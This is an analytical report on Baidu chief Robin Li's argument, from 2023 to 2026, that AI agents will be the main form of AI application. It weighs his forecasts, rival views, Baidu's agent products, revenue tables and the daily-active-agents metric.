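# Robin Li on AI agents as the main direction for AI applications

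## Who Robin Li is, what he means by an agent, and how his claim developed

Robin Li (Li Yanhong) is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, a Beijing internet company best known for its search engine. Since 2024 he has argued that agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with some independence, are the direction AI applications should take. He has made the case mostly at Baidu's own events, the Create developer conference each spring and Baidu World each November.

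Baidu has a financial stake in whether Li is right. It earns money from advertising, and Zhou (2024), in *Baidu told a sexy story*, described its AI applications as an attempt to find steady growth elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue directly related to AI made up 40% of the total, according to the earnings-call notes in Dolphin Research's *Baidu (Minutes): AI native marketing is the future second curve* (2025). Half of that AI revenue came from cloud infrastructure, which includes leased computing power and paid access to large models. A developer who builds an agent on Baidu's platform can become a customer for both, and Baidu can then show the agent to its search users. Li has been open about this. He told staff in 2024 that Baidu was the company best able to distribute other people's agents, and in May 2026, as Huanqiu reported, he called it a "platform company" that had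 built chips, cloud services, models and agents to support a boom in agent applications. His argument may still be right, but most of the figures cited for it come from Baidu.

### Model, application and agent

A foundation model is a large general AI model, such as Baidu's ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese), that can write, summarise or program but is not designed for a particular task. An application uses the model for a specific purpose. Chatbots and agents are both applications, but they differ in how work is split between the user and the software.

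An employee at a company with 300 supplier contracts might paste one into a chatbot, ask when it expires, write down the date, and repeat this with the next file. An agent would receive the whole folder, with the instruction to list every contract that renews automatically before June. It would open each file, find the renewal clause, enter the date in a spreadsheet, recheck files with conflicting dates, and return a list with the doubtful cases marked. The same foundation model could power both products. The difference is that the agent chooses the steps and carries them out, instead of leaving most of that work to the employee.

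In a talk to Baidu staff, whose text appears in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024), Li acknowledged that people define agents in various ways. He said a degree of autonomy mattered most. An agent, in his account, can use tools by itself, reflect on its work and improve. He placed agents between the "copilot", which helps a person who checks everything before release, and the "AI worker", which would do whole jobs alone.

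Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, gave a more technical account of agents at Create in April 2024, according to Huanqiu's *王海峰称百度500万AI人才培养目标已提前达成* (2024). Baidu further trains a foundation model on examples of reasoning and on preferences between possible actions, and uses reinforcement learning to teach it to reflect on results. The trained model can read a tool's instructions and then call the tool when a task needs it. In the demonstration, a user about to travel for work asked about the weather and what to pack. The agent looked up the forecast online, ran code to draw a temperature chart, and chose suitable clothes for the week.

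Li also uses "agent" much more loosely. At Baidu World in November 2024, Yicai reported, he described agents as "your salespeople, customer service representatives, or assistants" and likened them to websites in the age of the personal computer and social media accounts in the age of the phone. An agent of this kind represents a company to the public and may do little beyond answering questions. Baidu's tool AgentBuilder lets people without programming skills make an agent from a few sentences. When Baidu announced in April 2024 that users had made over 30,000 of them, it did not say how many used tools or checked their own work. A forecast of millions of agents is far easier to meet with customer-facing assistants than with programs that could be trusted with the 300 contracts.

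### Ease, promise and dominance

Li has made several claims in favour of agents, which reports tend to conflate. One is that agents take little effort to build compared with other AI applications. Another is that they have the most potential and deserve the most investment. The boldest is that most AI applications will take the form of agents.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Agents could be easy to make and still go unused, as many easily made things do. The claim that agents are promising is a judgement about their value, and it could be correct even if they stayed a small share of all applications, provided that the few in use did very valuable work. The claim that agents will dominate is a prediction about the make-up of a market, so in principle one can check it by counting, as long as the meaning of "agent" does not widen to cover every application. Li did not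 make all of these claims at once.

### From applications to agents, November 2023 to November 2024

Li's claim began as a call for AI applications of any kind, without a focus on agents. At an industry event in Shenzhen in November 2023, he called the constant redevelopment of foundation models "an enormous waste of social resources" and asked instead for "AI-native applications at a scale of millions", meaning products designed around a model from the outset. *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’* (Confino, 2023) reported that he compared a large model to an operating system, on which developers would write the products people use. Baidu had released its latest model, ERNIE 4.0, the month before. Li said that neither China nor the United States had yet produced the best applications.

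At Create on 16 April 2024, Li presented agents as one of several directions worth attention, without ranking them above the others. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* (2024) lists them alongside mixture of experts, which he presented as a way for developers to draw on different models for complex problems, and small models, which are cheap and quick. The theme of the speech was that building with AI in general was becoming easier. Baidu's press release, carried as MarTech Series' *Baidu Presents a Suite of Toolkits and Models to Supercharge AI Creativity* (2024), quotes him as saying that people no longer needed programming skills to create "AI applications or agents", and that making an application would become as simple as making a short video. Wang went further than Li on agents that day, calling them an important direction that would lead to more applications.

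Li made his claim about the promise of agents on 4 July 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Liu (2024), in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, reported that Li was "most optimistic" about agents and expected more than one million of them, in fields from healthcare to agriculture. The Chinese account in Wenhui Daily's *打通堵点，产业化成更大增量* (2024) is slightly weaker, describing agents as the direction of AI development he favours, without a superlative. In both reports, Li warned developers against chasing a "super app" with a billion daily users and presented agents as the alternative.

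By September he had made this a statement of strategy. Sina Technology, a Chinese news outlet, published the text of his talk to staff on 11 September 2024. (The talk itself may have been earlier, since Sina's introduction describes it only as "a recent exchange".) Li told employees that the judgement that agents are the most important direction for large models was "actually not a consensus", and that few companies had committed to it as Baidu had. He also made his clearest claim about ease, now applied specifically to agents, saying that the threshold for them "is indeed very low". When he had called for applications in 2023, he explained, many people had no idea how to turn a model into one. Sun (2024), in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*, reports him as saying that agents gave them a "direct, efficient, and simple way" to do it. He did not quite say that agents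 were the easiest application of all, though that is a fair interpretation of his words.

Two months later, on 12 November 2024, Li made the dominance claim at Baidu World. In Yicai's English report, agents "will become" the dominant form of AI application and are nearing "an inflection point for explosive growth". The Chinese wording quoted by the business site yfchuhai is in the present tense: agents *are* the most mainstream form of AI application (最主流形态) and are about to reach their moment of explosion. The claim makes more sense as a forecast, since both versions place the explosive growth in the future.

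This was still a large shift from "not a consensus" in a short time, and the speech's headline number does not establish it. Li announced that developers' software was calling ERNIE 1.5 billion times a day, up from 200 million about six months earlier. Every kind of application makes such calls, including chatbots and simple text generators. The growth is good evidence that Chinese companies were using Baidu's models more, but it does not show how much of that use came from agents. Li also remarked that few leading technology firms had made agents as central to their strategy as Baidu had, which is in some tension with the idea that agents were already mainstream.

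### The forecast for 2025

In March 2025 Li put a date on the prediction. In a signed article on People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, he wrote that 2025 "may" become the first year of the agents' explosion. He expected agents to become practical because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The technology news site ijiwei reprinted the article in full. The article's title, a call to seize the opportunity of the breakout year, omits the "may", as does IC Online's English headline, *Baidu's Robin Li Predicts 2025 as the Breakthrough Year for AI Agents*. IC Online also dates the article to March 2024, which must be wrong because Li was responding to the government work report of 5 March 2025, the first to mention large models.

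The occasion helps to explain the tone. The work report had called for wide application of large models, and Li used the article to endorse that policy, ask for looser limits on driverless cars, and describe what agents could do for the public. He gave the example of a county in Yunnan where 600,000 farmers grow upland rice and very few scientists can teach them how. He wrote that an agent with an agronomist's knowledge could answer the farmers' questions by phone at any hour.

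Li's next big speech emphasized agents less than one would expect, given that he had just named a year as the year of agents. At Create in Wuhan on 25 April 2025, he talked mainly about applications and how they might survive as models improve, according to TechNode's *Baidu unveils big bets on AI apps and affordable models* (2025). He said a better model makes new products possible but can also make existing ones pointless by doing their job itself. "There will be lots of models," he told the developers, "but it's the apps that will rule." Agents featured chiefly as a product, Xinxiang, a mobile app that hands a user's task to a set of agents. Baidu launched it a month after the Chinese agent Manus had attracted wide attention.

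At Baidu World on 13 November 2025, Li shifted his emphasis again, from what developers should build to how companies should build AI into their organisations. According to Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li* (2025), he said that a company that internalises AI as a native capability turns intelligence from a cost into a source of productivity. Baidu also unveiled a "self-evolving" agent at the event, but it was secondary to this message.

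Li's forecast of an "explosion" cannot be scored cleanly because he gave no threshold for one. Manus and its imitators are evidence that interest took off in 2025, but Li's later remarks and Baidu's internal figures point to a later date. In May 2026, he said that AI products had only that year begun to catch on because of the application, whereas earlier successes had depended on the underlying model (TechNode, 2026). DoNews' *李彦宏：百度内部每天的活跃智能体数一年内增至 3.7 万* (2026) reported that the average number of agents active inside Baidu each day rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in the year to November 2026. Most of the growth at the firm that had promoted agents earliest and most loudly therefore came after the year he had named. The forecast holds up reasonably well as a guess at when agents would begin to attract serious attention, but it looks early, perhaps by a year, as a guess at when they would spread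 through ordinary work.

### Agents as the starting assumption, 2026

Early in 2026, in another talk to staff, Li equated AI applications with agents. This is the strongest and least informative version of the dominance claim, because if every AI application counts as an agent, agents dominate by definition. In an interview with *Time* that year, he still stressed applications in general over chips or models alone (Campbell, 2026, *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*).

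At Create in Beijing on 13 May 2026, Li said that the industry had moved from competition between models to competition between agents. TechNode reported his reasoning that users would pay for an AI that gets things done, whether or not it can think. He proposed measuring "daily active agents", the number of agents that complete work for users on a given day. According to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026), he wanted this measure to replace the counting of tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter the use of a model. He also predicted that the world could one day have more than 10 billion daily active agents. In July 2024 he had expected over one million agents. The new figure is ten thousand times larger, and it excludes agents that have been built but are not used.

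By Baidu World on 12 November 2026, Li no longer seemed to feel that agents needed defending. He said the next phase of AI was the "intelligent organisation". TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026) reports that he advised companies to organise work by task across job boundaries, write down what employees know so that colleagues and agents can reuse it, and measure each workflow so that it can improve. Caixin's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026) observed that Baidu stressed how AI would remake companies because it was promoting its agents and looking for users.

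Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026) reports that Li also conceded in the speech that AI had not delivered the economic benefits people expected. He blamed the buyers' habits and compared the situation to early electrification, when companies installed new motors but left their factories unchanged.

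## The case for millions of agents, and the rival views

Li's case for agents starts from the premise that a model creates no value until somebody applies it. In July 2024, he called foundation models without applications "worthless", whether open-source or closed, according to 新浪科技's *Li Yanhong* (2024). Sequoia Capital data cited in an article on yfchuhai lend this some support, showing that Nvidia took $50 billion in chip orders in 2023, while all generative AI companies together earned $3 billion. Li still held this view at a business summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, where he divided AI into chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications, and said its final value lay in the applications, as Eastmoney's *百度集团董事长李彦宏* (2026) reported. He also warned of a bubble if businesses failed to turn their use of AI into higher profits, according to TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li warns of AI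 bubble risk* (2026).

### Why easy agents should mean many agents

Li recommended agents to companies that did not know what to do with a model. 新浪科技 reported that in the July 2024 speech he called agents the easiest AI application to develop, a stronger claim than he made to staff that September.

Agents need to be easy to build because nobody knows in advance which AI products will work. According to an analysis on yfchuhai, applications can only break through if there are a great many of them, since one or two will succeed. A hotel that would never commission an app could create a booking assistant in an afternoon by describing it, and drop it a month later if guests ignored it. Thousands of hotels could do the same, and the good ideas would spread.

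Li's forecast of more than a million agents follows from this. They would work in fields such as finance, education and manufacturing, each serving a need too narrow for a mass product. His favourite example was parcel delivery. A courier company used a model to read orders from a photograph or a sentence, which cut the time to place an order from over three minutes to 19 seconds. The model also handled more than 90% of after-sales problems. Li argued that such gains add up to more than the mobile internet was worth. The example shows that a dull application of a model can be valuable, but it does not require an agent.

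The yfchuhai article that cites Sequoia supports the argument with the price of mobile data in China, which fell from 131.3 yuan per gigabyte in 2014 to 3.75 yuan in 2020. Livestreaming and short video took off as the price fell. Cheaper data did bring experiments, as Li's argument predicts. But according to the same article, the boom also produced new super apps, so the precedent is also a warning that low costs can lead to many attempts and still leave a few winners with most of the users.

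### Agents as the new websites

When Li compares agents with websites, he means that agents will become the carrier of content, services and information. He admitted to staff that this was Baidu's "insight" or "bet". He stresses that, as with a website, anyone can start an agent, but a skilled maker can take it very far. Like its website, a company's agent can list products and shop locations, but it can also answer a customer's question or recommend something unprompted.

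Li compares agents to both websites and social media accounts, and in one respect the social media account is the closer comparison. The owner of a website can move it to another host and keep the address, while an agent made on Baidu's platform relies on Baidu for its model, its hosting and many of its visitors.

At Baidu World in November 2024, Li sorted agents into four kinds. Company agents represent a business, and DataFunTalk's *Baidu World 2024* gives the carmaker BYD's agent as an example. Role agents represent a character or a person, such as a digital presenter for livestreams or a version of a scientist known as the "farmer academician". Tool agents do a particular kind of task for anyone who needs it. KrASIA's *Baidu is all-in on AI, but Sora-style advances remain premature* describes one such agent, a whiteboard where users combine text, images and video from Baidu's document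 and storage services. Industry agents use knowledge of a particular trade, and Li's example was a legal assistant.

The kinds overlap (a law firm's agent could be both a company and an industry agent), and some support the forecast better than others. Company and role agents could plausibly run into the millions, because there are millions of companies and people to represent. There is no need for a million whiteboard agents, so most of the number must come from agents that represent a company or a person.

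### How users would find them

In October 2024, Li raised the problem of how people would find the right agent among a million. People use an agent by conversing with it, so they cannot flick through agents as they do short videos, and a feed that learns from what they skip has little data to learn from. At a round table the following month, whose contents appeared on the investment site 扬帆创投, he argued that search remained the efficient way to match people's needs with agents once there were a great many of them. A person would type a request into Baidu and might get an agent as the result, which would then ask for any other information it needed.

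The conclusion suits Baidu. A commentary by the stock-analysis app 市值风云 (2024) concluded that once an ecosystem of agents took shape, Baidu's search would be the "first entrance" of the AI era. The reasoning still has some force, because someone who types "can my landlord keep my deposit?" has stated a need far more exactly than someone who lingers on a video. Li establishes that agents need a channel that matches them with users, but not that the channel must be a search engine, since a company can put its agent on its own site and a general assistant can choose one on the user's behalf.

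His solution also fits poorly with his dislike of super apps. Baidu's main app has more than 700 million monthly users, according to company figures cited in KrASIA's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*. If a million small agents depend on that app for visitors, users will still reach them mainly through one app.

### One assistant for most things

Baidu's largest Chinese rivals have spent heavily on the idea that people will settle on one main assistant. ByteDance has concentrated resources on Doubao, which passed 100 million daily users by the end of 2025. Alibaba based its own attempt at a super app on Qwen, and Tencent offered a billion yuan in digital gifts to draw people to Yuanbao. KrASIA put the industry's spending race in 2026 at 6 billion yuan. Deloitte China's *百舸争流，驶向超级入口* (2024) had offered a rationale for such strategies, predicting that large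 models would certainly give rise to a new "super entrance" for users.

The case for one assistant is strong. It can remember a user's habits, hold the permissions to their calendar and payments, and spare them from choosing among many similarly named agents. A general model also removes much of the reason for separate products. Peter Steinberger, who founded the agent project OpenClaw, says that 80% of smartphone apps are already "dead". If one capable agent can replace those apps, it can presumably replace separate agents too.

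In July 2024, Li warned against the search for such a product, calling it a "super application trap" left over from the mobile era. He said a "super capable" application matters more. That November, he said AI resembled an industrial revolution lasting 30 to 50 years, so no super app would appear within a year or two.

Later events support Li's criticism of the obsession with daily users, but not his forecast of a million specialised agents. Cheng's *Baidu wants daily active agents to become AI’s next value metric*, an article sympathetic to Baidu, says that each extra user of an AI product adds computing costs, so a vast free audience can become a liability. It contrasts OpenAI's ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude, which has far fewer users but was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $14 billion a year at the start of 2026. Audience size is evidently a poor guide to value. But Claude is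 a general product from a single company, so its success is not evidence for specialised agents. Doubao fell well short of a billion daily users, but its growth showed that one assistant could attract a very large audience within about a year of Li's remark.

### Models first

Executives from other companies at the July 2024 conference thought the models themselves still needed the most work. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, argued that large models give machines a new, humanlike ability to think and should not be treated as better tools. According to Wenhui Daily, he concluded that the core task was to make models more like people, who use sight and sound as well as text to solve problems. Xu Peng, a vice-president of Ant Group, said that training models on several kinds of data from the start was the "right path" to artificial general intelligence, according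 to the Shanghai government's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024).

On this view, a better model improves every application at once and makes new ones possible, while clever design cannot make up for a model that is unable to follow a long task. Li himself gave evidence for this in 2025, when he credited reasoning models with making agents practical and warned developers that a better model could make their products pointless.

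Li answered in May 2026 that applications had now taken over from models as the reason AI products catch on, conceding that models had come first until then. He said in TechNode's *Baidu Create 2026* (2026) that the new products did not depend on any one model and were systems that were built on top of models, stayed online and carried out tasks over time.

Li has always acted as though models still need work. In the September 2024 talk to staff, he predicted that the gaps between models would widen and said that models needed investment for years, perhaps more than a decade. Baidu later set up one unit to pursue the best possible results and another for smaller, cheaper models. In August 2026 it told investors that ERNIE would return to the first tier of AI, implying that ERNIE had dropped out (IT之家, *百度 2026 Q2 业绩会实录*, 2026). A company in that position gains if customers believe that the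 model matters less than what they build on it, although Li was already arguing this in 2023.

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whom the advice is for. Li was telling the hundreds of Chinese firms with their own models to stop duplicating one another's work. A furniture maker or a small software company cannot advance frontier models anyway, and should build applications whether or not models come first. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, said at the same conference that applications were not yet good enough for the existing models, nor models for the existing computing power, which is compatible with both views. The remaining dispute is whether a company that can build both models and applications should put additional money into one or the other, and Baidu has chosen to fund both.

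### Thin layers over a model

Another objection to the website analogy is that if anyone can make an agent from a few sentences, a competitor can copy it just as easily, and the next model may do the job without those instructions. Such an agent is a thin layer over somebody else's technology. yfchuhai reported in November 2024 that agents were still highly controversial and that many people doubted they could become the new form of application, though it named none of the doubters.

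Baidu's early figures are consistent with the doubt. The platform had attracted 800,000 developers by then, and Baidu's search was distributing agents to users over 10 million times a day. If each developer had made only one agent, the average would have been about a dozen uses a day. Popular agents surely got many more, so this rough calculation suggests that many others were hardly used. Many websites are hardly visited either, yet the web succeeded. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against measuring success by the number of agents than against the idea of agents.

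Li's defence is that agents can be easy to build and still have a high ceiling. At the July 2024 conference, Ant Group chairman Jing Xiandong described what might move a simple agent towards that ceiling. He said general models lack specialist knowledge, handle complex decisions badly and can converse without getting work done. Ant therefore gave its agents a large store of professional knowledge and a decision procedure modelled on how experts think. These additions make an agent hard to copy, but they also mean it is no longer easy to build.

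By November 2026 Li was saying something similar. In the speech that Xinhua reported, he argued that a company that writes down its employees' know-how gains an ability that others cannot copy, poach or buy. This is a good answer to the charge of thinness, but it moves the value from the agent to the knowledge behind it. Six months earlier he had predicted that people would generate software for a single need and then throw it away, which separates ease of creation from lasting value even further. The low threshold explains why there will be many agents, but it gives no reason to expect that most of them will be worth keeping.

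### The general-purpose agent

In May 2026 Li described chatbots as the first-generation entry point to AI and general-purpose agents as the second. Chatbots gave people access to information, he said, while agents complete their tasks and have a higher "value ceiling". These general-purpose agents sound like the single assistant that he had spent two years warning developers not to pursue.

Baidu's products suggest that Li meant a single entry point to specialist agents. The company's announcement (Baidu, 2026) presented a general-purpose agent, DuMate, alongside specialised agents for coding, digital presenters and other work. Xinhua reported that in November Baidu turned DuMate into a unified entrance to all of its specialist agents, so a user states a task once and a specialist can still do it.

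In 2024 the plan was for people to find agents through search, and those agents would often belong to outside companies or developers. A general-purpose agent can choose the specialist agent for the user, which weakens the argument that search must do the matching. The specialists that users reach through Baidu's general-purpose agent are Baidu's own. When Li listed the company's four types of agent early in 2026, he named search, digital humans, coding and "self-evolving" agents, all of them Baidu product lines, in place of his earlier categories of company, role, tool and industry agents.

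The large numbers he cites have also changed in meaning. His 2024 figure of a million agents referred to different products from many makers, like websites. His 2026 figure of 10 billion refers to agents at work on a given day, and he now imagines one person directing a fleet of them. A single general-purpose product could account for millions of that total by running many copies of itself. Inside Baidu, much of the specialisation now takes the form of "skills", stored know-how that agents can reuse. The company counts more than 20,000 of them.

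Li still claims that AI must do many kinds of specialised work, and he can fairly say that a main entry point for users is consistent with that claim. He has largely given up the idea that many independent developers would each offer an agent for the public to seek out. His position on who owns the entry point is now close to that of the rivals whose race he called a trap.

### Observations that would separate the views

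The best evidence would be how a general-purpose agent handles a request such as contesting a parking fine. If it usually does the work with its own model and tools, the advocates of one assistant are right. If it passes the job to an agent that a law firm built and maintains, Li's market of many makers survives, but users reach it through a general-purpose agent. The share of agent use that begins with a search query would show whether Li was also right about how users would find agents.

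One could test the claim that models come first by putting a new model into last year's agent and last year's model into a new agent, then comparing how many tasks each pair completes. To test the charge that agents are thin, one could count how many of the agents made in a given month still have returning users a year later, after a stronger general model has come out.

The number of daily active agents cannot show which of these views is right, because a billion copies of one company's assistant and a billion agents from a million makers would give the same count.

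## Baidu's agent products and the evidence that they are used

In 2024 Baidu mainly offered tools for others to build agents, but by 2026 it mainly promoted its own finished agents. It also went from publishing the number of agents created and developers registered to publishing the number of active agents. Neither kind of figure shows how many agents customers pay for.

### What the products do

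Baidu presented AgentBuilder and AppBuilder in April 2024. AgentBuilder is for people who cannot program, while AppBuilder is more powerful and is meant for developers who want control over how the software works, such as which documents it searches before answering.

Miaoda, unveiled that November, builds a working application from a plain-language request. Suppose a baker asks for a web page that lists the day's bread and takes orders. As KrASIA described the process, one agent writes the text, another searches the internet for current information, and a third supplies the pictures. A coding agent builds the page and puts it online. A quality-control agent tests it and, if the order button does nothing, works with the coding agent to fix it. The baker never has to touch the code. Cheng tells of an eight-year-old who used Miaoda to make an umbrella-sharing program for a school. This is good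 evidence that the tool is easy to use, but not that anyone used the program to borrow an umbrella.

Xinxiang, the mobile app of April 2025, applied a similar division of labour to everyday requests.

Famou is for industrial planning problems with too many possible solutions to try them all. A port, for example, has to decide which ship goes to which berth, which equipment serves it and which cargo moves first. Famou searches for better plans by proposing one, testing it and using the result to improve the next. According to a sponsored article in Caixin for which Baidu supplied the data, the engineers behind ERNIE use a similar system, ERNIE Evolve, on their own code. They set a goal, mark the code that the system may change and use their existing tests to judge the results. The system then makes changes, runs experiments and records both failures and successes. In one test on Baidu's chips,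 its best version of the code generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the original. Another change slowed the model by 14%, and engineers can check the record to avoid trying it again.

A laser-cutting company uses Famou to plan how four robot arms can cut one workpiece without colliding. Baidu says planning now takes about ten minutes instead of four to eight hours. The laser-cutting company has run the whole process for a single workpiece and is still testing other types and mass production.

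Baidu released the first version of DuMate, its general-purpose agent, in March 2026 and a phone edition in May. According to Baidu's announcement, DuMate can read a screen, operate software and process files. One hotel group used it to build a pricing agent that adjusts room rates using the hotels' management system and data from the travel site Ctrip. Baidu reports that room revenue at the trial hotels rose by 10%. Without a comparison with similar hotels over the same weeks, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agent rather than the season.

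字母榜's *大厂混战AI办公，百度搭子靠什么抢占身位？* (2026) describes DuMate as competing with other office agents, including Tencent's WorkBuddy and new office products from Doubao and Qwen.

### Agents made and agents used

Baidu's early figures mostly counted what people had made or signed up for, such as 30,000 agents in April 2024 and 800,000 developers in November 2024. An agent stays in such a count even if nobody opens it again after it is created, and a developer may register only out of curiosity.

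The 1.5 billion daily calls to ERNIE that Li announced in November 2024 don't show how many people use it, because one user can generate many calls. Miaoda's agents, for example, may call the model dozens of times to build one customer's page. Reports of the growth also vary. KrASIA wrote that calls had risen nearly tenfold in six months, but a rise from 200 million to 1.5 billion is 7.5-fold.

Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) is the better source for user numbers. It reports that ERNIE Assistant, the company's consumer assistant, had 202 million monthly users in December 2025. That figure includes anyone who asked the assistant even one question that month, so it doesn't show how many people had an agent complete a task for them.

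It is unclear whether Baidu still offers AgentBuilder. The software directory Seektool listed it in January 2026 as a way to create and deploy agents, but directories can keep listing products after they are discontinued. Baidu's large product announcement that May was about other things. It is also unknown how many agents made with AgentBuilder still have users.

Events at Baidu's rivals suggest that the share may be small. In July 2026 Doubao and Qwen both announced that they would shut down the agents their users had made, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026). The closure date was 15 July, when new Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect. A blog post, *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* (2026), says that Doubao had 8 million agents, and that people had made 3 million with OpenAI's comparable tool,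 of which only about 159,000 were publicly listed and active. The post gives no source for these numbers, so they are rough at best. If the Doubao figure is anywhere near right, that app alone had several times the million agents in Li's 2024 forecast before its owner closed them all at twelve days' notice.

The closures mainly show that a count of agents created can mean little. They are weaker evidence against agents in general, because most of the products at issue were chat characters and the rules concern lasting emotional interaction. By the blog's account, the rules exempt customer service and work assistants, which would include many of the company agents Li had in mind. Yicai reports that ByteDance kept Coze, its separate agent-building tool, open.

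### What customers pay for

Baidu divides its AI revenue into cloud infrastructure, AI applications and AI-native marketing, none of which consists of agents alone. AI applications include Baidu's document library, Wenku, and its online storage service. AI-native marketing revenue comes from advertisers, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss* reports that it includes agents and digital humans, the on-screen presenters that Baidu sells for livestreams and video. The figures below are rounded and in billions of yuan. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from Baidu's annual results announcement, and those for the third quarter of 2026 come from 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

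| | 2024 | 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 14.8 | 19.8 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| AI applications | 9.8 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| AI-native marketing | 2.4 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| All three | 27.0 | 40.0 | 9.6 | 13.2 |

The marketing line in Baidu's accounts is the closest match to Li's 2024 idea of agents as a company's salespeople. Revenue from it quadrupled in 2025, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was 15% lower than a year earlier. Baidu blamed changing competition and its decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term income. Monthly users of its app also fell from 708 million to 604 million in the year to September 2026. Agents that depend on Baidu's search traffic for customers will struggle when that traffic shrinks.

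Some of the earlier growth may also have been existing advertising in a new form. A clinic that moves its budget from an ordinary search advertisement to an agent adds to Baidu's AI revenue without paying Baidu any more. Baidu's total advertising revenue fell 22% to 11.9 billion yuan in the same quarter.

All of the growth in AI revenue over that year came from infrastructure. Combined revenue from applications and marketing fell from 5.4 billion yuan to 5.0 billion. Infrastructure revenue could be indirect evidence that agents are used, because agents need computing power to run. Li said in November 2026 that demand, once mostly for training models, was now evenly split between training and running them. But customers also run chatbots, video generators and search tools on the same machines, so the 8.2 billion yuan is evidence that companies are buying AI, but not of how much they spend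 on agents.

According to the research firm IDC, cited in the sponsored Caixin article, Baidu ranked fourth in China by revenue from selling access to language models, behind Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. IDC put the whole market for model services at 10.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, almost ten times its size a year earlier. The journalist 任 (2026) was more critical of Baidu, writing in *转向B端、启用孙天祥，百度AI还剩几张底牌？* that people comparing China's leading models now rarely mention ERNIE.

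### Daily active agents

In May 2026, Li proposed daily active agents (DAA) as a successor to daily active users, the measure on which mobile apps had competed. Cheng adds that an agent counts only if it completes a task from beginning to end in real conditions.

Li objects to counting tokens because they measure what goes into the work. A company's token bill can double because its staff are doing twice as much or because a badly designed agent keeps rereading the same file. Cheng compares tokens to units of electricity, and a factory is not usually judged by how much power it uses. Li returned to the point in November, saying that executives were asking why their spending on tokens kept rising while revenue and profit did not.

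Li is right about this, although tokens are a cost only to the customer and bring Baidu revenue. Revenue from outside customers' token use on Baidu's cloud platform was more than twelve times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Baidu has also opened an exchange where companies can compare suppliers' prices for models, and it earns a fee when they choose another supplier's model.

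Daily active agents (DAA) is also an imperfect measure, because agents differ in the value of the work they do. Cheng's example of the value it should capture is Qingdao Port, where Famou reportedly improved the efficiency of the automated terminal's operating system by 10.21%, on top of what Baidu says was an already highly optimised baseline. The figure is Baidu's own, and "efficiency" could mean more containers per hour, shorter waits for ships or less idle equipment, which are worth very different sums. Even if the figure is exactly right, DAA might count Famou at the port as one agent, the same as an agent that renamed a folder of photographs, so the total would not reflect the size of the improvement.

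This also makes Li's forecast of more than 10 billion daily active agents hard to assess. He gave no date for reaching that number, which is more than one agent for every person alive. The total also depends on what counts as an agent. The five agents that build the baker's page might count as five or one. Li has also described a digital human as an agent one can see, so every virtual livestream presenter could add to the figure.

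Baidu's managers appear to want measures besides DAA. In August 2026 the company put DuMate, Miaoda and Famou in a new agent unit. LatePost's *百度智能云分拆平台产品事业部* (2026) reported that the unit would track daily and monthly users, how many of them stay, paying customers, and the share of tasks completed from start to finish, but did not list DAA. Of these measures, paying customers who stay are probably the best evidence, because they have judged the agent's work and chosen to pay for more of it.

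### Baidu's agents at work

The fullest DAA figures available are for Baidu itself. While its daily active agents rose from about 5,000 to 37,000 in the year to November 2026, DoNews reported, the number of "effective tasks" they completed each week rose from about 84,000 to more than 1 million. Dividing weekly tasks by daily active agents gives:

- 84,000 ÷ 5,000 = about 17 at the start of the period
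- 1,000,000 ÷ 37,000 = about 27 at the end

The number of agents grew about sevenfold and the number of tasks about twelvefold, while tasks per daily active agent grew by around 60%. This is mildly encouraging, because the ratio would have fallen if Baidu had merely switched on thousands of idle agents. But most of the rise in tasks came from having more agents, and the ratio does not track individual agents, since different ones may be active on different days.

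The calculation gives every "effective task" equal weight, though one might be an audit of a department's accounts and another a reminder about a meeting. A shift towards smaller tasks would therefore raise the ratio even if the agents accomplished less. The count also does not measure the quality of the results or the time employees spent correcting them. If an agent drafts a report in two minutes and a manager takes an hour to fix it, the report can still count as an effective task.

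Agent counts are also easy to inflate. A team with one agent that does 27 tasks a week could replace it with three narrower agents that do nine each. Its daily active agents would triple with no more work done. If the team then split every task into three steps and counted each step as a task, tasks per agent would return to 27 and the team would look three times as productive. There is no evidence that anyone at Baidu has done this, but people tend to find ways to inflate a number once a chief executive makes it the measure of success.

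Measures of time are more informative. Baidu offered its digital-human department as an example of the "intelligent organisation", Li's theme that November. A new graduate there used an internal agent to finish in one day a job that would previously have taken people in five roles at least ten days. Companies like to publicise such cases, so the 28.8% fall in delivery time across the department's 564 product updates in the third quarter is a more believable guide to the new arrangement's effect on ordinary work. That is a substantial gain if the updates were of similar size before and after, but it is far smaller than the rise in the number of agents.

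The other examples still involve plenty of people. Baidu says AI now automates 40% of its internal audit process, while auditors check the results and add their experience to the system's rules. It has also introduced engineers who work directly with clients to fit agents to their businesses, and it counts more than 100 uses across finance, energy, manufacturing and other industries. An agent that changes how a company operates seems to need skilled people to install it, unlike a simple assistant.

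### Li's warning about profits

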